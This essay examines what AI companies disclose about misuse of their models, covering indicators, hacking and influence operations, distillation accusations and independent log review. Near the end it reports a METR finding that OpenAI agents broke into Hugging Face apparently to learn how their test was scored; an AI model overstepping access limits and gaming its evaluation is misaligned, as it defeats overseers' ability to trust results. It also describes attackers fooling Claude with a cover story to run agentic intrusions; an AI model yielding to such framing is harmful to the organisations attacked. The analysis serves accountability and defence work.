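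Exposing how a company detects misuse is a more lasting problem. Nimmo gave an example from 2019, when influence operations began to use AI-generated faces as profile pictures. Within about a week, investigators noticed that the eyes were always in the same place, however the head was turned, and one of Nimmo's colleagues built a tool to find such pictures automatically. Nimmo said that attackers now try to avoid widely known giveaways, and OpenAI's October 2025 report describes persistent attackers who seemed to have changed their behaviour to remove some telltale signs. At the hearing, chairman Andrew Ogles worried that China was "watching to see how you detected it".

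An AI company therefore has good reason to keep secret exactly what triggers its automated checks. But an attacker who reads a server's address in a report learns only that the company found the server, but not how the company found it. Graham publicly told Congress that Anthropic uses classifiers (automated screening tools) and YARA rules to look for suspicious activity, so the company evidently thought a general description was harmless.

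### What do companies owe to victims?

Naming a company that has just been hacked could expose it to lawsuits, and to attacks by other criminals before it has repaired its systems. If AI companies named victims without permission, victims would probably be less willing to help investigators. Security agencies also withhold victims' names, as in the Salt Typhoon advisory.

Confidentiality justifies withholding victims' names, but rarely attackers' addresses. In September 2026 Anthropic published some indicators while still describing most victims only by sector. Some indicators do need care, because a fake login page may have the victim's name in its address, or an attacker may be working from a server that belongs to an earlier victim. AI companies also have a special difficulty when attackers use stolen access keys, because the account in the platform logs then belongs to an innocent customer,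 and its records may mix that customer's work with the attacker's. A company can deal with these cases by removing those entries.

### Could the details help imitators?

Security researchers have long published details of attacks because they believe that attackers often know them already and that defenders are too numerous and scattered to tell individually. When they find a new software flaw, they usually tell the software's maker first and publish after a fix or a deadline. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *information hazard* for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The case for publishing conflicts less with this concern than it may seem to, because whether a detail does more to help or harm depends heavily on what kind of detail it is.

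| Detail | Use to an imitator | Use to a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' addresses and domains | Almost none | High, especially for finding past intrusions |
| Names of common tools | Low, since they are easy to find | Moderate, for checking whether existing monitoring detects them |
| Prompts that defeated safeguards | Possibly high, until the company blocks them | Low for most organisations, high for other AI companies |
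| Victims' names | Moderate, as a list of weak targets | Low, except for the victims' customers and suppliers |
| Method behind the 80 to 90% | None | None for detection, high for judging the threat |

Prompts are the hardest case. Easterly wanted to see them, and they would help researchers judge how easily the attackers had fooled Claude. But Graham said all AI models are susceptible to this type of misuse, so a prompt that worked on Claude might still work on other models after Anthropic had blocked it. Sending the exact wording to other AI companies and publishing a summary seems reasonable. Anthropic published the gist of the cover story, and an imitator could probably write the rest without much trouble.

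One security blogger complained that Anthropic had given capable hackers a blueprint and defenders no data. The November report does outline how the attackers' system worked, but the addresses Anthropic withheld would have been almost useless to a copycat. Fear of imitation therefore does not explain well what Anthropic chose to publish and withhold.

But the blueprint probably did little harm. The same blogger thought that anyone who could get Claude Code to write a useful program could have built the system. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that this way of working had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, and that free programs such as PentAGI reproduce much of the system. The November report may have given some attackers the idea, but a program they can download and run helps them much more.

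None of these reasons applies to the method behind the 80 to 90% figure, which does not go stale, identify a victim or give attackers anything they could use. Anthropic more likely withheld the method because it was rough. Graham called the related figure of a ten-person team a "preliminary estimate". Saying the same about the percentage might have spared Anthropic some criticism. Semafor's *Cybercrime as marketing material works for Anthropic* quotes Australian academics who warn that vague disclosures can "trigger consumer scepticism and backlash".

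## Would publishing indicators let outsiders check the companies' claims?

Indicators let outsiders check some of an AI company's claims, mainly that an attack happened and who was behind it. But an address looks the same in a victim's logs whether a person or an AI model ran the attack, so publishing GTG-1002's addresses would not have helped anyone judge the 80 to 90% figure.

### Anthropic's September 2026 report

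On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a report on operations it had disrupted since December 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, it is the company's most detailed account of such misuse. The November 2025 report had no indicators, but this one includes them for five of the six groups in its hacking section and for several other operations.

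| Case | Operation | Indicators published |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian espionage, mainly against Ukraine and Europe | An indicator list, and the names of seven pieces of malware |
| GTG-50014 | Data theft and extortion by suspected members of the ShinyHunters group | Attackers' addresses, Telegram group numbers, places they sent stolen data |
| GTG-50020 | Extortion, then attacks on AI companies | Attackers' addresses |
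| GTG-50021 | A fake reseller of Claude that stole customers' passwords | An indicator list |
| GTG-50029 | A hacktivist attacking European political parties | Attackers' addresses, domains and services |
| GTG-30006 | Iranian spyware aimed at people in Iran | Traces on infected machines, Telegram control channels, network behaviour |
| GTG-15001 | Dating apps that passed off AI personas as people | Domains, an address, app names |
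| GTG-84005 | A platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia | Domains, addresses, code repositories, fake accounts |
| GTG-10007 | Espionage by a Chinese-speaking group | None |

These indicators vary in usefulness. The traces that GTG-30006's spyware leaves on a computer could help a victim find it. The address in the dating-app case belongs to a relay that carried the operation's requests to AI models, so the apps' users would never have seen it. Another AI company could search for it, though. In some of the surveillance cases, Anthropic's "indicators" are descriptions that nobody can search a network for, such as the official vocabulary that a Chinese operation used in its reports on religious leaders.

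The omission of GTG-10007 is the most surprising, because it is the case most like GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations, broke into an education-technology company and a retailer, and found previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic places the group's operators in Changsha and identifies two of them as undergraduates, one of them a former intern at a named Chinese security company. Readers learn a good deal about the attackers but almost nothing that would help them find an intrusion. Anthropic may have a good reason for not naming the security product, since other attackers could look for the same flaws, but it could still publish the group's addresses.

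Anthropic left the countries, institutions and specific agents out of its five cases on biological research. Its stated reason is that the people involved are working scientists, whom it does not accuse of intending harm and whom publicity could endanger. That seems fair to me, but it leaves outsiders with no way to check those cases.

Anthropic does not explain why it is publishing indicators now but did not in November. The criticism may have influenced the change. In the dating-app case, Anthropic sent details specific to the app stores to Apple and Google. It comes closest to stating a policy when it says it limited that case's list to infrastructure that the operator controlled and that was "useful to the community". By that standard, it could probably have published some of GTG-1002's addresses too.

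The change seems to have drawn less attention than the original omission. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* covers the September report at length without mentioning the indicators.

### What the technique lists add

Critics had also asked for ATT&CK numbers. Anthropic supplied many in June 2026, when *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched the activity of 832 banned accounts from March 2025 to March 2026 to the catalogue. Anthropic summarized what each account had done and extracted the techniques from the summaries, which produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. The most common family of techniques was developing tools such as malware, and 69% of the accounts had used Claude for this. Only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, which means spreading between machines inside a victim's network.

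The study also gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They included only accounts with enough detail to identify techniques, so the percentages may not hold for everyone who misuses Claude. The data are anonymised, and outsiders cannot recalculate the scores from the original activity. Verizon used some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches, but the study does not describe Verizon checking the logs.

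GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 although it used only 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts used. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to the group's use of Claude to connect the stages of an attack and decide what to do next, and they point out that ATT&CK has no technique numbers for that behaviour. So even a complete list of GTG-1002's ATT&CK techniques would have left out what Anthropic considered most important about the campaign.

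MITRE, the non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, has since added the campaign to it as entry C0062. The entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, from scanning a target's addresses to creating a hidden account. Security teams can compare this list with what their own monitoring detects, which is an improvement on the November report.

But the entry is not independent confirmation. MITRE cites the same source for every technique, almost certainly Anthropic's November report, since the descriptions follow it so closely. The entry also omits three techniques that Guru and colleagues attribute to the group, including SSH, a common remote-login service. MITRE is a little more cautious than Anthropic about attribution, calling the group a "likely China nexus" actor. People who find the campaign in a respected catalogue could easily assume that MITRE investigated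 it, when it probably only classified what Anthropic reported.

### What a match can prove

If a software company found one of GTG-50014's addresses in its logs on the day that someone copied its customers' data, the match would be good evidence that the group attacked the company and that Anthropic had identified the right address. Publishing addresses also makes a report easier to disprove. If many likely victims searched their logs and found nothing, or if an address turned out to belong to a harmless scanning service, critics would have specific evidence to cite.

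A match between published indicators and a victim's records would not show what Claude did. Anthropic says that in one of the ShinyHunters thefts, the attackers took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and that AI agents did nearly all of the work. The victim could confirm the number of tokens and the time it took. But a person with an ordinary script could copy as many tokens in the same time, so only the platform logs would show whether an agent had chosen the steps.

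The same problem arises with propaganda, even though the posts are public. Anthropic reports that a post by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa exactly matched text that Claude had generated, and it links to an archived copy of the post. Readers can't check the match, because only Anthropic can see Claude's text.

OpenAI's 2026 reports mostly cover propaganda and scams, and outsiders can often check that these operations exist. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a Russian-run think tank that claimed to be based in Israel. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the think tank's website and found 34 were copied from elsewhere. A reader with a search engine could repeat that check. But OpenAI also said that its models had not generated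 the website's content, which a reader could not have confirmed from the site.

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a similar operation in October, involving a Russian-controlled research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know who they worked for. Much of what the centre published seemed to be the staff's own research. A journalist could perhaps confirm this by interviewing them, but would still need OpenAI's logs to find out what the Russian operators had asked ChatGPT to do.

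OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes scammers who posed as lawyers and offered to recover money that people had lost to earlier scams. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms had publicly warned about the scam, so it was real. The scammers' messages suggested that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this.

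### When the attack and the logs both leave evidence

The best confirmation comes when someone who has seen the attack and someone who has seen the logs reach the same conclusion. This happened in October 2025. Volexity had inferred from UTA0388's phishing campaign that the group was using language models. OpenAI separately described a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that overlapped with UTA0388 and had used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware. One account's email address had reportedly sent some of the phishing messages.

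A shared email address links a particular ChatGPT user to particular attacks, which makes it far stronger evidence than a shared working day or a similar choice of targets. It suggests Volexity's inference was right, but it does not show how much of the campaign ChatGPT produced. To find that out, someone would have to compare the messages victims received with the text in OpenAI's logs. Even that might not be enough, because users of the same accounts asked ChatGPT what more they could automate using DeepSeek, a Chinese model whose logs OpenAI cannot see.

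GTG-20006 is a weaker example. Anthropic says the group broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to pages that delivered malware. It notes that Microsoft had described this method two months earlier, in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft's report supports that part of the case, but Anthropic's investigators could have read it before finishing their own, so the agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. Microsoft's report also does not confirm Anthropic's most striking claim, that AI agents rebuilt the group's malware whenever a security product detected it. Researchers who collected many versions of the malware could see how quickly it changed, but a good programmer with automated tools can also release new versions quickly.

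Malware that contacts a language model is an exception, because the file contains the instructions to the model. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described one example, PROMPTSTEAL, in July 2025, four months before Google's separate report. CERT-UA called it LAMEHUG and linked it with moderate confidence to APT28. Anyone with a copy can read the prompts and see that the malware requests commands from the model to collect information about the computer and copy documents. Even without platform logs, outsiders can therefore judge fairly well what the AI contributes once the malware is running, but they cannot tell whether APT28 used AI to choose its victims or write the malware.

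Publishing a sample can also help people correct a mistake. In August 2025 the security firm ESET found a program on VirusTotal that used a language model to write its own scripts for searching, copying and encrypting files. ESET named it PromptLock and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware, though the firm had seen no attacks and suspected that the program was an unfinished prototype. It was a prototype that researchers at New York University had uploaded during testing. They recognised their work and contacted ESET, which updated its account.

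PromptLock ran an openly available OpenAI model on the user's own machine, so OpenAI would have had no logs of it. If ESET had announced only that criminals had built AI-powered ransomware, without describing the program or where it came from, the researchers who built it might not have recognised it.

### Did Chinese companies copy Claude?

In the September report, Anthropic also accuses seven Chinese AI companies of illicit *distillation*, which here means secretly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. It attributes the campaigns to specific companies with "high confidence". Serious accusations against named competitors need better public evidence than a case about an anonymous hacker.

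| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic counted | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The other two companies are SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax resold access to Claude through a shell company to collect such records.

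Anthropic describes the methods in some detail and gives the number of fraudulent accounts in several cases, but it publishes no indicators and mostly does not explain how it linked the accounts to each company. It does not name MiniMax's shell company, so readers cannot look up who owns it. Its counts of exchanges are precise, but they are not evidence of who was behind them.

Some of the accusations would be fairly easy to test. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi. Customers who kept those answers could compare them with the usual output of both models. An answer in which "Kimi" called itself Claude would be suggestive but not conclusive, because a model trained on Claude's text might make the same mistake. Anthropic does not give the dates. Publishing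 them would do it little harm and would help customers work out which answers to check.

CyberScoop notes that in the same week NSA, CISA and the FBI also accused Chinese AI companies of "systematic" distillation of American models. Their advisory is strong support if the agencies had their own evidence, but much weaker if they relied on what the American companies had told them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning that had begun by early July. OpenAI's logs are separate from Anthropic's, so this report makes it more likely that the practice is real. But both companies compete with the same Chinese firms, so both have an interest in accusing them.

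CyberScoop names five of the accused companies and reports that none of them replied, which is poor evidence either way. I think the claim that large-scale distillation is happening is well supported, but the case against each company still depends mainly on Anthropic's own claims.

### Letting an outsider read the logs

When a question can be answered only from platform logs, a company can let an independent reviewer read them under a confidentiality agreement and publish the conclusions. In August 2026 the evaluation group METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the test they were taking was scored. Hugging Face could hardly have worked that out from its own records.

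A reviewer of the GTG-1002 logs could count how often the operators, rather than Claude, chose the next step, and how many of Claude's reported successes were false. The reviewer could also say what the 80 to 90% figure was a percentage of. None of this would require publishing a victim's name or a prompt that other attackers could copy.

The reviewer would have to trust the company to hand over all the relevant logs, or have enough access to search for them. Even complete logs would not record the time people spent building the attack system or checking stolen data. Many operations also now use more than one company's models. For example, the dating-app operators in Anthropic's September report used Claude for conversation and other models for pictures and suggested replies. A reviewer would need logs from each provider to measure how much AI did in a case like that.

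The logs may not always exist. One platform in Anthropic's biology cases reached Claude through a service that promised not to retain its users' data. The platform's developers also used Claude outside that service, through unauthorised resellers and fake accounts, so Anthropic presumably has some record of their work.
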